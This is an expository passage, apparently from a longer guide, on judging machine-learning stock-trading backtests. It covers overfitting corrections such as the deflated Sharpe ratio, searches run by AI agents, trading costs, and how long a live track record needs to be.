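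Later tests were less encouraging. Prata and colleagues (2023), in *LOB-Based Deep Learning Models for Stock Price Trend Prediction*, tested fifteen networks on new data and found all were much less accurate than on the original data. Briola, Bartolucci and Aste (2024), in *Deep Limit Order Book Forecasting*, found that accuracy on Nasdaq stocks depended on how each stock trades, and that accurate forecasts did not necessarily give usable trading signals. They recommend measuring how often a model gets a complete trade right, from purchase to sale.

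The $50 share illustrates the problem. Suppose a model predicts one-cent moves in the midpoint, half the spread, and is right 60% of the time. A trader who acts on a forecast rise buys at $50.02. If the midpoint rises to $50.02 and the spread stays at two cents, she can sell at $50.01 and loses one cent. If it falls to $50.00, she sells at $49.99 and loses three:

average result = 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × (−3) = −1.8 cents per share

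She would lose a cent on each trade even if the model were always right. At 60% accuracy, the midpoint would have to move ten cents, five times the spread, for her to break even on average.

The forecast is still useful to someone who has to buy the share anyway. Buying before a predicted rise instead of just after it saves her an average of 0.2 cents a share, or 0.4 basis points. A trader can also avoid paying the spread by posting an offer to buy and waiting, but other traders are most likely to accept it when the price is about to fall. Her profit then depends on her speed and her place in the queue, which a model's accuracy on recorded data doesn't measure.

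## Allowing for the number of models tried

A backtest that uses only the data available at each date can still mislead if it is the best of many. Suppose 100 people trade on coin tosses for five years. Most end up with a profit near zero, but the luckiest has a record that looks like skill. Similarly, when a researcher tests 100 models on the same past data and reports only the best, its result is partly luck. Choosing a model or trading rule in this way is called backtest overfitting.

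### The best of many worthless models

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give a formula for how good the luckiest result should be. If N models have no skill, their results are independent and the backtest covers y years, the best annual Sharpe ratio is on average about:

expected best = (1/√y) × [(1 − γ) × Z(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z(1 − 1/(N × e))]

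Here γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The factor 1/√y is the standard error of the Sharpe ratio of a single worthless model. For 100 models over five years, the two Z values are 2.33 and 2.68:

(0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68) / √5 = 2.53 / 2.24 = 1.13

| Independent worthless models | 5 years | 10 years | 30 years |
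|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 1.13 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 1.03 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 1.73 | 1.22 | 0.70 |

If 45 independent strategies with no skill are tested on five years of data, the best of them can be expected to show an annualised Sharpe ratio of 1. This expected maximum rises slowly after the first hundred or so trials, and it is lower for longer backtests.

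The formula can also show that luck from repeated trials doesn't explain most of a result. The four-layer network of Gu and colleagues, for example, had a Sharpe ratio of 1.35 over thirty years with stocks weighted by size, almost twice what the best of 10,000 worthless models would reach. Hindsight in the choice of predictors may still have raised that figure.

*Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (Nikolopoulos, 2026) simulates a researcher who tests up to 1,000 strategies on random daily returns. She keeps the one with the largest absolute *t*-statistic, because she could reverse a rule that reliably loses money, and then tests it on separate, later data.

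| Strategies tried | Average size of best *t* | Best *t* above 1.96 | Average size of *t* on later data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 5.3% | 0.77 |
| 10 | 1.90 | 40.2% | 0.81 |
| 100 | 2.79 | 99.9% | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 3.48 | 100% | 0.80 |

After 100 trials, a "significant" discovery is almost certain. The last column stays near 0.80, the mean absolute value of a standard normal variable, because the later data were not used to choose the model.

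### Counting a neural network's trials

A neural network project can reach 1,000 trials without anyone intending a large search. Ten random starts, five architectures, four sets of inputs and five starting dates for the training data make 10 × 5 × 4 × 5 = 1,000 backtests. Publishing only the best training run, as in the S&P 500 example earlier, is one form of such a search. Abandoned models also count as trials if the researcher would have reported them had they worked.

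These trials are not independent, though. Two networks that differ only in their random start will make similar trades, so chance will affect their results in similar ways. If every pair of worthless models has a correlation of ρ, the expected best ratio is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.8, the expected best ratio among 1,000 models over five years falls from 1.46 to 0.65, about the same as for eight or nine independent models.

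Researchers often try to summarise this in an "effective" number of trials. Nikolopoulos uses:

effective trials = N² / (sum of the squared correlations between all pairs of models)

The sum includes the correlation for each pair of models in both orders and each model's correlation with itself. If all correlations between different models are 0, the sum equals N and the formula returns N. If they are all 1, the formula returns 1.

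The formula works well when models fall into many separate groups, but it can be badly wrong when they are all alike. For the 1,000 models with a correlation of 0.8, it gives 1.6 trials instead of eight or nine. In one of Nikolopoulos's simulations, with 500 strategies and the same correlation, the best *t*-statistic averaged 2.07, twice what the formula implied.

His test of boosted trees is a more worrying example. He tried 400 settings on random returns, and the formula gave an effective count of 2.9 trials. Three independent trials would produce at least one *t*-statistic above 1.96 about 14% of the time, but the best setting did so in 88% of simulations. Judging by the table above, the 400 settings produced about as much false evidence as 50 independent ones. One reason is that a flexible model has already fitted itself to the noise before anyone compares settings. Neural networks can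 do this too, so a low effective count doesn't rule out a high risk of false results.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned the expected best result into a test. The calculation has two steps:

threshold = √V × [(1 − γ) × Z(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z(1 − 1/(N × e))]

DSR = Φ( (S − threshold) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skewness × S + (kurtosis − 1) × S² / 4) )

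V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across all the trials, S is the highest of those ratios, measured per period, T is the number of periods and Φ converts the result into a probability. The skewness and kurtosis terms allow for lopsided and extreme returns. A strategy with many small gains and a few huge losses has a less reliable Sharpe ratio than the usual formula suggests. Researchers usually ask for a DSR above 0.95.

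Gençay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, applied the test to an AI agent that built trading strategies for 453 large US stocks. After 102 trials on data from 2017–2021, the best strategy had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.69. The threshold was 1.21, which implies that the trials' ratios had a standard deviation of about 0.48. Five years of data give a standard error of roughly 0.45, so:

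(1.69 − 1.21) / 0.45 = 1.07, and Φ(1.07) = 0.86

The strategy failed the test, though its score would have been above 0.999 if it had been the only one tried. From 2022 to 2025 its Sharpe ratio was 0.18, compared with 0.60 for holding all the stocks in equal amounts.

The result depends heavily on the choice of N. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) uses an effective number of trials so that near-copies don't count separately. In later work with similar searches, Gençay estimated that 100 trials amount to only six to eight independent ones. Setting N to seven in the example, and changing nothing else, raises the DSR to 0.99, so the strategy passes. But this allows for correlation twice, because similar trials have similar Sharpe ratios, which already makes V smaller. A researcher who reduces N should therefore measure V across the independent groups only.

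The usual DSR cut-off of 0.95 is also stricter than it looks. The best of 100 independent worthless models reaches it only about once in 700 searches, not once in 20, so many strategies with real but modest skill will fail. Short tests make such failures more likely. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) had 545 trials and only 139 test days, so its threshold was a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 a day, or about 4.1 a year, which hardly any genuine strategy could beat.

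The test also does not catch leakage. Gençay deliberately included a strategy that used the next day's return, and it had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 and a perfect DSR of 1.00.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

Another approach asks whether the process of picking a winner works at all. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, define this probability as the chance that the best model in the selection data ranks below the median in other data. Researchers usually estimate it like this:

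1. Record every model's returns over the same dates and cut the history into 16 blocks.
2. Use eight blocks to pick the best model and the other eight to test it.
3. Record the winner's relative rank in the test blocks, ω, where 0 is the bottom and 1 the top.
4. Repeat for all 12,870 ways of choosing eight blocks from 16.

probability of backtest overfitting = share of splits with ω ≤ 1/2

If all the models are worthless, the winner's later rank is random and the probability averages about 50%. A low probability means that models which did well in one half tended to do well in the other.

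In Gençay's tests, a search over nine settings of classic trading rules had an 83% probability of backtest overfitting, so picking the best setting was worse than picking one at random. For an AI agent's search over exchange-traded funds, the probability was 80%, and the Sharpe ratio of the best performer fell from 0.37 to −0.23 in later years.

The measure's weakness is that it uses only ranks. It gave a probability of just 1% for the strategy whose ratio fell from 1.69 to 0.18. Most of the agent's other strategies lost money, so the winner could still rank above them even when its own profits nearly vanished. The method also needs the full return history of every model, and adding obviously bad models makes the winner look more reliable.

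### The reality check

Halbert White's reality check, from 2000, tests whether the best of many models really beats a benchmark. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) describes it as a bootstrap, a method that builds artificial histories by drawing repeatedly from the real one:

1. For each model k, compute g(k), the average amount by which its return beat the benchmark's.
2. Draw blocks of days at random until they make a history as long as the original, using the same days for every model. Some days will appear more than once and others not at all.
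3. Compute each model's average gain in the artificial history, g*(k), and record the largest value of g*(k) − g(k).
4. Repeat this a thousand times or more.

p-value = share of artificial histories in which the largest g*(k) − g(k) is at least the largest g(k)

Subtracting g(k) removes each model's advantage, so step 3 shows how far the best of them can beat the benchmark by luck alone. Suppose the best of 200 networks beat the benchmark by 5% a year. If the largest difference is 5% or more in 180 of 1,000 artificial histories, the p-value is 0.18 and the network's lead could easily be luck.

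Every model uses the same artificial days, so the method preserves the correlations between models and nobody has to estimate an effective number of trials. But it needs the returns of all the models, including abandoned ones. Including many poor models can also make a good one harder to detect, because they add to the luck in step 3 even though they have no chance of being the best. Peter Hansen's 2005 version reduces this problem by treating poor models differently. A later extension by Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf identifies every model that beats the benchmark, not just the best.

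### A higher bar for significance

The simplest correction is to require a larger *t*-statistic. In 2016 Campbell Harvey, Yan Liu and Heqing Zhu surveyed hundreds of published predictors of stock returns and concluded that the usual threshold of 2 is too lenient, as the course text *Backtesting and Validation* also teaches. They recommended at least 3 for a new predictor. Since *t* is roughly the annual Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years, a strategy with five years of data needs a Sharpe ratio of about 1.34 to meet the higher threshold, instead of 0.89.

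A fixed threshold takes no account of how many models a particular researcher tried. The chance that at least one of 100 independent worthless models has a *t*-statistic beyond ±3 is 24%, and with 1,000 models it is 93%. The Bonferroni correction adjusts for this by dividing the significance level by the number of trials:

required p-value = 0.05 / N

For Gençay's 102 trials, this requires a *t*-statistic of about 3.49. The agent's best strategy had a *t*-statistic of 1.69 × √5 = 3.78, so it passed this test, although it failed the deflated Sharpe ratio test.

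Harvey and Liu also developed a "haircut" that adjusts a reported Sharpe ratio for multiple tests (Harvey, 2013). The Bonferroni version multiplies the strategy's p-value by 102 and converts the result back into a Sharpe ratio. This lowers the 1.69 to about 1.08, a haircut of 36%. The later ratio of 0.18 was much lower still, but four years of data are too few to say that the haircut was wrong. Bonferroni is usually too harsh when trials are similar, because it counts each one as a separate chance of a lucky result.

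### How large the problem is

These corrections need either the number of trials or the returns from each one, and outsiders rarely have this information. Bailey and colleagues complained in 2014 that researchers almost never report the number of trials behind a published backtest. Researchers may not know the number themselves, because they drop models early, change a rule after looking at a chart and borrow ideas from papers that used the same data. *QuantCortex* (2026) suggests that when the trial history is incomplete, researchers should report results as conditional on the strategies they did record. Reporting results this way is honest but does not remove the bias.

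The fall in performance after a backtest ends still gives indirect evidence of the damage. In 2016 Thomas Wiecki and colleagues studied 888 trading algorithms from Quantopian, a website where users wrote and tested their own strategies. The backtested Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later ratios, and the gap between the two was larger for users who had run more backtests. Some of the later records were only six months long, so even a perfect measure of skill would have explained only a modest share of the variation. The link between the gap and the number of backtests is therefore better evidence of overfitting.

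Antti Suhonen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2017 from 215 strategies that investment banks had sold to clients. The median strategy's Sharpe ratio was 73% lower in live use than in its backtest. The fall was more than 30 percentage points larger for the most complex strategies than for the simplest. Overfitting would explain this difference, because a complex strategy has more settings to tune. Markets and competition may also have changed, but it isn't obvious why that would hurt complex strategies so much more.

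Nikolopoulos proposes a check for when nobody can count the trials. The researcher runs her entire procedure, including the choice of inputs and settings, on artificial returns with no predictability. If the procedure often finds "significant" results on later artificial data, it is flawed.

He tried this with a deep learning model that traded an S&P 500 fund. On real data after 2015, the model beat holding the fund by 0.39% a year before costs, with a p-value of 0.93. It also traded on 89% of days in volatile periods and 69% in calm ones. Much of this difference came from volatility alone rather than a response to information, since the figures were 79% and 69% on artificial returns with volatility clusters but no predictable direction.

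The check can't repeat a person's judgement, however, and passing it is weak evidence of skill. Nikolopoulos also simulated returns with a real but weak pattern, in which 5% of any unusually large daily move carried over to the next day. A breakout rule tuned to find it gave significant results on later data in only 16% of simulations.

### Do published predictors replicate?

Hundreds of researchers have searched the same US stock returns for predictors, and the number of predictors they have tried is huge but unknown. Kewei Hou, Chen Xue and Lu Zhang retested 452 published predictors in 2020. When they limited the influence of very small companies, 65% had *t*-statistics below 1.96, and 82% fell below 2.78, a threshold that allows for multiple tests.

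Other researchers found that most predictors hold up. In 2022 Andrew Chen and Tom Zimmermann rebuilt the predictors by following the original papers closely. Of the 161 with clear original evidence, 98% again had *t*-statistics above 1.96. In 2023 Theis Jensen, Bryan Kelly and Lasse Pedersen estimated that about 82% of 153 predictors replicate in the US, and found that most also worked in a dataset covering 93 countries.

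Much of the disagreement is about what counts as replication. Chen and Zimmermann's result mainly rules out errors and invented numbers. It doesn't rule out luck, because a chance pattern in the original data would reappear when the calculation was repeated on the same data. Hou and colleagues applied a stricter test by also changing the portfolios. Many predictors that failed it still work among very small companies, where trading is difficult.

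Jensen and colleagues also use a different statistical method. Under a Bonferroni correction, every additional predictor makes it harder for the others to count as significant. Their method instead estimates all the predictors together and pulls each estimate towards zero and towards the estimates for similar predictors. If ten related measures of how cheap a stock is all predict returns, each becomes more credible. This seems reasonable for predictors with a common economic cause, but it can't correct for failed predictors that nobody published. The international data help more with that problem, since most of the original searches used only US stocks.

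Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trained, Frozen, or Absent*, describe the dispute as one about how large the multiple-testing problem is, not whether to correct for it. For neural networks, the dispute mainly concerns the inputs. Even if all the predictors are genuine, a researcher who trains 1,000 networks on them and reports the best one will overstate how well the network can forecast.

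### Searches by AI agents

AI agents make trials cheap. In Gençay's *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026), a search of 100 strategies cost about $1.80 with GPT-4.1 or $6.80 with Claude Sonnet 5, and took 28 to 80 minutes. *EvoQuantLab* (2026) warns that better automated search can raise the effective number of trials, because the agents use each backtest to design the next strategy.

Software can record every trial, which human researchers rarely do. Gençay's records show that in most of the full-length searches, between 40% and 70% of the agents' strategies nearly repeated an earlier one, with a correlation of at least 0.95. Gençay counts 100 trials as six to eight independent ones, while another measure, based on average correlation, gives 14 to 32. For worthless strategies over five years, the expected best Sharpe ratio would be about 0.6 with seven independent trials and 0.9 with 32,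 compared with 1.13 with 100.

Gençay ran 53 searches. In 16 of them, the agent reported its best strategy with no threshold to beat. In the other 37, it could report a strategy only if the strategy's Sharpe ratio beat a threshold that was updated after every trial and resembled the one in the deflated Sharpe ratio. It reported a strategy in only one of those 37.

None of the selected strategies had a Sharpe ratio significantly above zero on later data, including the one that passed the threshold, which had a ratio of 0.58. For US stocks, the later data covered only four years, so a strategy would have needed a ratio of about 1 to be significant. The threshold changed what the agents reported but did not help them find better strategies.

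A single search can still produce a very misleading result. In *Hard to Fool*, Zhang (2026) let a language model propose strategies, which fixed code then tested in three stages. Each strategy could enter the last stage only once. One strategy sold same-day-expiry options on a Nasdaq-100 fund, but only on Mondays and Tuesdays. Its Sharpe ratio was 2.94 in the first stage, 3.34 in the second and 0.26 in the third. The last stage covered just six months, so bad luck could explain some of the drop, but the restriction to two weekdays looks like typical overfitting.

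Most of Zhang's roughly two dozen research campaigns found nothing. One tested 232 simple rules for exchange-traded funds, and four passed the first stage. Some of the four bought after prices had fallen for 20 days, and others bought after prices had risen for 20 days. Since rules with opposite conditions passed, they reflected only the funds' rise during the period. Three of the four went on to the second stage, and all three failed.

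### Fixing the design in advance

A researcher who tests one finished model on untouched data needs no correction for earlier trials, but keeping the data untouched is difficult. Bailey and colleagues point out that researchers usually know how markets behaved in the period they set aside, and may use that knowledge unintentionally. Researchers may also change the model after seeing the result and test it again, and each test adds a trial.

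Pre-registration addresses the second problem. The researcher writes down the model, the test and the standard for success before seeing the results. Sarkar published such a test in June 2026, in *Does Regime-Gated Attention Help Stock Return Prediction?* The study began with a transformer designed to weight groups of inputs, such as momentum and volatility, differently depending on market conditions. An earlier version of the study did not mention that a forecast of zero was more accurate than this network.

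Sarkar made all design choices on S&P 500 data from 2016–2022 and sealed the data for 2023–2025. In the first period, the special transformer did no better than an ordinary one. Its main feature, changing the weights of groups of inputs with market conditions, had no effect because the weights stayed almost equal. Adding the transformers to a combination of other forecasts lowered the combination's Sharpe ratio after costs, so Sarkar left them out of the system chosen for the final test. That system averaged the rankings from boosted trees, ridge regression, a small neural network and two simple reversal rules.

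The table shows the average correlation between the forecast and actual rankings of stocks, and the annual Sharpe ratio after costs of 5 basis points per trade.

| Forecast horizon | Sharpe ratio, 2018–2022 | Sharpe ratio, 2023–2025 | Rank correlation, 2023–2025 | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days (primary test) | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.0003 | 0.49 |
| 5 days (secondary test) | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.0172 | 0.038 |

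The primary test failed, and without pre-registration it would have been easy to leave it out and present the five-day result as the main finding. Doubling the five-day p-value to allow for the two horizons gives 0.076, which is not significant at the 5% level. Sarkar does not treat the result as confirmed. Three years of data are too few to show that a Sharpe ratio of 0.34 differs from zero. The stocks were chosen from the index's current members, so both periods have some survivorship bias.

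Chen, Zhang and colleagues first reported that a network with a simulated quantum circuit had a Sharpe ratio 72% above that of the best conventional model tested. That test covered only 22 trading days, for which an annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 3.4. When they later tested over 241 days, the result was no longer significant. In the new tests, which compared several versions of the network, the best deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.17.

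Sarkar's sealed years had already passed when the study began, so pre-registration could not rule out knowledge of how the market had behaved. Waiting for new data does rule it out. Bailey and colleagues cite Leinweber and Sisk, who presented a strategy at a conference and promised to publish its results six months later. Nobody could have tuned the strategy to those months, but six months is too short to separate skill from luck.

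## Subtracting trading costs

A model can pass every test for leakage and luck and still earn nothing, because those tests usually ignore the cost of trading. Suppose an investor holds $1 of long positions and $1 of short positions for every $1 of her own money, and her model picks entirely new stocks each month. She has to sell the old long positions and buy new ones, then buy back the shares she shorted and short others. That is $4 of trades for each $1 invested. If the portfolio gains 1.5% a month before costs and each trade costs 25 basis points:

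net return = 1.5% − 4 × 0.25% = 0.5% a month

At 37.5 basis points a trade, trading costs cancel the entire return. Costs vary much less from month to month than returns do, so they lower the average return but hardly change its standard error. If costs took about two-thirds of a gross return with a *t*-statistic of 4.5, the *t*-statistic would fall to about 1.5, although the forecasts would be just as accurate.

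Most strategies replace only part of the portfolio each month, but published turnover figures are easy to misread. If an investor replaces 65% of each side (long and short), a researcher may report turnover of 65%, 130% (adding the two sides) or 260% (also counting sales and purchases separately). *What Drives the Performance of Machine Learning Factor Strategies?* notes that Gu and colleagues did not consider trading costs, although the long-short portfolio from their four-layer network had monthly turnover above 100%.

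### What a trade costs

The broker's commission is usually the smallest cost for a large investor. The bid-ask spread tends to matter more, since a trader who buys at the ask or sells at the bid loses half the spread on each trade. For the share in the order-book example, quoted at $50.00 and $50.02, half the spread is 2 basis points. For a tiny company quoted at $4.95 and $5.05, it is 100 basis points, and replacing both the long and short sides of a portfolio of such stocks every month would cost 4% a month.

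Market impact is the price movement that an investor's own order causes. Jensen, Kelly and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning and the Implementable Efficient Frontier*, assume that trading 1% of a stock's daily volume moves its price by 0.1%, and that the movement grows in proportion to the order:

cost in dollars = 0.1 × (order size)² / daily volume

A $5 million order in a stock with a daily volume of $500 million costs $5,000. A $10 million order costs $20,000, because it moves the price twice as far and the trader pays for that movement on twice as many shares. Other estimates have impact growing more slowly, roughly with the square root of the order's size, but the total cost still rises faster than the sum traded. This limits a strategy's capacity, the amount of money it can manage before market impact uses up its profit.

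To sell a share short, an investor has to borrow it and pay the lender a fee for as long as the position is open. The fee is usually well below 1% a year for large companies but can exceed 10% for shares that many people want to short. A fee of 12% a year lowers the short side's return by one percentage point a month, and trading less often does not reduce it.

### Profits in stocks that are hard to trade

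Avramov, Cheng and Metzker (2023) found in *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions* that much of the profit from deep learning comes from stocks that are difficult to trade. Their long-short portfolios of US stocks, weighted by company size, earned 0.95% to 2.18% a month before costs in 1987–2017, depending on the method, with alphas of 0.62% to 1.87% against six known factors (Advisor Perspectives, *The Promise of Machine Learning*, 2023).

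According to finews.asia, risk-adjusted returns fell by 62% when the researchers excluded the smallest companies, by 68% without companies that lacked a credit rating, and by 80% without financially distressed ones. An 80% fall would reduce even the highest alpha to 0.37% a month. At 25 basis points a trade, the cost of replacing 37% of both the long and short sides each month would equal that alpha.

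Profits were also higher when markets were volatile and illiquid, which is when spreads are usually wide. The strategies did keep making money in crises such as the 1987 crash, which is useful to investors. Advisor Perspectives reports that traditional methods lost a similar proportion of their returns under the same restrictions, so the weakness is not specific to neural networks.

Azevedo, Hoegner and Velikov are more optimistic in *The Expected Returns on Machine-Learning Strategies*. They tested nine strategies on 2005–2021, after US exchanges had switched to quoting prices in cents and spreads had narrowed. Their models could use up to 320 predictors, but each only after researchers had published it. In an earlier version of the paper, an LSTM earned 1.63% a month before costs and 1.42% after. Its alpha after costs was 1.20% (*t*-statistic 3.46). In the later version, which averages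 five training runs for each network, the alpha is 1.18% (*t*-statistic 3.02). Both alphas are measured against six factors whose returns are also net of trading costs.

The cost estimates favour the strategies, because Azevedo and colleagues subtracted effective spreads, estimated from detailed trading records, but not market impact or borrowing fees. Costs came to about 20 to 25 basis points a month in the earlier version. With 60% to 70% of each side replaced every month, that implies only about 9 basis points a trade. At 25 basis points a trade, the LSTM would still earn about 1.0% a month, but the elastic net's net return would fall from 0.64% to about 0.2%. The result is therefore fairly robust for a small investor who can short cheaply, but it is much weaker evidence for a large fund.

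Luck from trying nine strategies doesn't explain the LSTM's alpha either, since both LSTMs in the later version exceed the *t*-statistic of about 2.77 that a Bonferroni correction for nine trials requires. The three-layer feedforward network, which Gu and colleagues favoured, falls short, with an alpha of 0.69% and a *t*-statistic of 2.32. A bigger worry is that much of the LSTMs' lead comes from one episode in seventeen years, the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Most of the other strategies lost heavily in 2009, while the LSTMs did not.

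The two studies conflict less than Azevedo and colleagues suggest. Avramov and colleagues included many years with wide spreads, and they too found deep learning profitable in recent years and in long positions. Azevedo and colleagues kept small companies in the sample but gave them little weight, and found that the LSTM's returns were not concentrated among the very smallest.

An earlier claim is harder to accept at face value. *Enhancing stock market anomalies with machine learning* (Azevedo and Hoegner, 2022) reported that its best models' returns remained significant with round-trip costs of up to 2%. A round trip is a purchase and a sale, so replacing all the long and short positions every month would take two round trips and cost 4%, about twice the gross monthly returns of 1.8% to 2.0% that the paper found. The result can hold only if the strategies replaced less than half of each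 side a month. The best models were also selected from more than 250, which is another reason for caution.

### How much of the loss comes from costs

In later tests by Azevedo and colleagues, trading costs reduced returns less than either of two other corrections to a conventional backtest. The average strategy's monthly return fell by 46 basis points when the models could use only published predictors. It fell by another 34 when the test began in 2005 instead of 2000, and by 23 more after trading costs. Altogether, the average Sharpe ratio fell by about 57%, leaving most strategies with a lower ratio than the market's.

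The experiment by Esakia and Goltz, which compared ridge regression with a neural network under increasingly realistic conditions, gives a similar order. Swedroe (2026), in *Machine Learning in Investing*, reports that the network with many predictors earned about 1.45% a month after very small companies and unpublished predictors were excluded but before costs were subtracted. Those exclusions therefore accounted for about 2.18 percentage points of the total fall from 3.63% to 0.79%, and costs for only about 0.66. However, one reason to exclude very small companies is that their shares are so expensive to trade.

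Much of the network's apparent advantage came from tiny stocks and hindsight, and disappeared before trading costs were subtracted. In the conventional backtest, using a network and using more predictors each added roughly 1% a month. At the intermediate stage, which still ignored costs, the network's advantage over ridge regression fell to about 0.40% with many predictors and was insignificant with few. The gain from more predictors shrank less, from about 1.20% in the conventional backtest to 0.70% after costs.

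Trading costs changed which predictors were worth using. Including last month's return as a predictor added 41 basis points a month in the conventional backtest but only 3 after costs.

These net returns already assume careful trading. Esakia and Goltz replaced a stock only after weighing the forecast gain against the cost of the switch. This rule cut costs by 66% to 72% but turnover by only 25% to 40%, so it mainly avoided the most expensive trades. According to CXO Advisory's *Realistic Machine Learning Stock Portfolio Performance* (2025), Esakia and Goltz measured trading costs as half the effective spread, which leaves out market impact, as the LSTM study also did. Without short selling, the network with many predictors beat the market benchmark by 27 basis points a month after costs.

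### Forecasting further ahead

One way to reduce the effect of trading costs is to look for signals that last. Suppose buying and later selling a stock costs 1.2% in total. One signal predicts an extra return of 1% next month and nothing afterwards, while another predicts 0.4% a month for six months. A model trained on next month's return gives more weight to the first signal, even though trading on it loses 0.2% after costs and trading on the second earns 1.2% over the six months.

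David Blitz and colleagues proposed training models on returns over longer horizons for this reason. According to Azevedo and colleagues, this improved performance even after a flat cost of 25 basis points a trade. Holding the stocks for longer without changing the training horizon helps less, because the model still chose them for next month's return. When Azevedo and colleagues extended the holding period to two months, the average net return rose by only seven basis points a month. Their other attempts to cut costs, such as excluding small or expensive stocks, on average lowered gross returns by more than they saved.

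Longer forecast horizons have limits too. In the 2023 study by Cakici and colleagues that CXO Advisory describes, yearly forecasts did badly after 2000 for the shares of large companies, which are the cheapest to trade.

### Training on returns after costs

Chen and colleagues accept that trading costs could reduce the profits of machine-learning portfolios, but argue that researchers should include these costs when they train the model. Usually, a researcher first trains a model to forecast returns and then builds a portfolio from the forecasts, so the training doesn't take into account which forecasts will be expensive to trade on.

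Jensen and colleagues combined the two steps. Their model resembles the market-timing network with random features, but it chooses positions in individual stocks:

1. It converts 115 characteristics of each company into as many as 512 random features.
2. A weighted sum of the features gives a target position in each stock.
3. Each month the investor moves only part of the way from her current position to the target, and more slowly in stocks that are hard to trade.
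4. Training chooses the weights that maximise average return after costs, minus a penalty for risk.

With the level of risk aversion in their main test, the training objective is:

average net return − 5 × variance of net return

They tested it on large US companies from 1981 to 2020, for an investor whose wealth grew with the market and reached $10 billion in 2020. The table compares it with four other ways of building a portfolio. The Sharpe ratios are annual, and the last column shows how much the investor trades each month per dollar of wealth.

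| Method | Gross Sharpe ratio | Net Sharpe ratio | Monthly trading per $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best mix of risk and return, ignoring costs | 2.00 | far below zero | $56.33 |
| Buy top tenth, short bottom tenth | 1.10 | −11.87 | $2.60 |
| Forecast one month, then allow for costs | 1.36 | 1.11 | $0.61 |
| Forecast three horizons, then allow for costs | 1.33 | 1.16 | $0.40 |
| Train directly on returns after costs | 1.43 | 1.38 | $0.32 |

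The method that performed best before costs was therefore unusable after them. Most of the recovery came from accounting for costs at all, since the two-step methods already had net ratios above 1. Training directly on net returns added about another 0.2. Jensen and colleagues estimate a probability of about 95% that this approach serves the investor better than either two-step method.

The −11.87 exaggerates how badly a real investor would do. It corresponds to an average cost of about 6.3% per dollar traded, which under the impact formula means orders of around 63% of a stock's daily volume. Nobody would place orders that large, and the formula's starting point was an order of 1% of daily volume. Trading costs for the method trained on net returns were about 0.2%, which implies more realistic orders of 2% of daily volume.

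After costs, measures of a company's quality and of how cheap it is mattered most to the new method, and recent price reversals hardly mattered. But last month's return, which is used to predict such reversals, had been one of the two most important predictors in the network of Gu and colleagues, so ranking predictors by forecast accuracy can be a poor guide to which ones make money after costs.

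Jensen and colleagues also measured how returns change with the investor's wealth. At a volatility of 14% a year, an investor with $1 billion earned 22% a year above the riskless rate after costs, and one with $10 billion earned 19%. Both figures are probably too high, because the test begins in 1981, long before researchers had published many of the predictors, and the costs include only market impact. They leave out the fees for borrowing shares to sell short. The method holds $3.60 of positions for every $1 of wealth, so if half of them are short, each percentage point on the annual borrowing fee would cost the investor 1.8% of her wealth a year.

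Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Meets Markowitz*, also found that training the forecast and the portfolio together worked better than the usual approach of forecasting first and then building the portfolio. But good cost management doesn't require a neural network. Barroso, Saxena and Wang used forecasts from simple regressions, managed trading costs and kept risk near a target, and their portfolios could reach net Sharpe ratios above 1.

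## Comparing the test with results in live markets

A forecast recorded before the outcome is known cannot contain leaked information, and nobody can quietly replace it with a better one afterwards. Live trading results also include actual trading costs, which a backtest has to estimate. Live records are therefore the cleanest evidence available, but they can still be misleading.

A list of open funds leaves out those that failed. Suppose 100 funds have no skill, their returns average zero with a volatility of 10% a year, and each closes after its first losing year. After three years, the list would show only about 12 funds, with average gains of about 8% a year. The most successful firms also publish little, because disclosure helps competitors and the firms may not need outside money.

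### How long a record has to be

Most live records are also too short. Since a *t*-statistic is roughly the annual Sharpe ratio S times the square root of the number of years:

years needed = (t / S)²

A strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs (2 / 0.5)² = 16 years of returns to reach an expected *t*-statistic of 2. At that point its *t*-statistic has only a 50% chance of exceeding 2. Raising the chance to 80% takes about 32 years.

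| True Sharpe ratio | Years for an expected *t* of 2 | Years for an 80% chance of *t* above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 44 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 32 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |

In 2012 Bailey and López de Prado published a version with the same skewness and kurtosis terms as their later deflated Sharpe ratio. Here S is measured per month:

months needed = 1 + [1 − skewness × S + (kurtosis − 1) × S² / 4] × (t / S)²

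A strategy with many small gains and a few large losses might have monthly returns with a skewness of −2 and a kurtosis of 10. At an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5, it would need a record of about 21 years for that ratio to be two standard errors above zero, compared with 16 years if returns were normally distributed. Few firms leave a model unchanged for that long, so a long record is mostly evidence about the skill of the people who keep rebuilding the model.

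### The M6 competition

Forecasting contests avoid the problem of unreported failures, because the organisers see every entry. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest covering 50 US stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds. Every four weeks from March 2022, for twelve rounds, teams estimated the probability that each asset's return would rank in each fifth of the 100. They also submitted a portfolio, which could include short positions. The prizes totalled $300,000.

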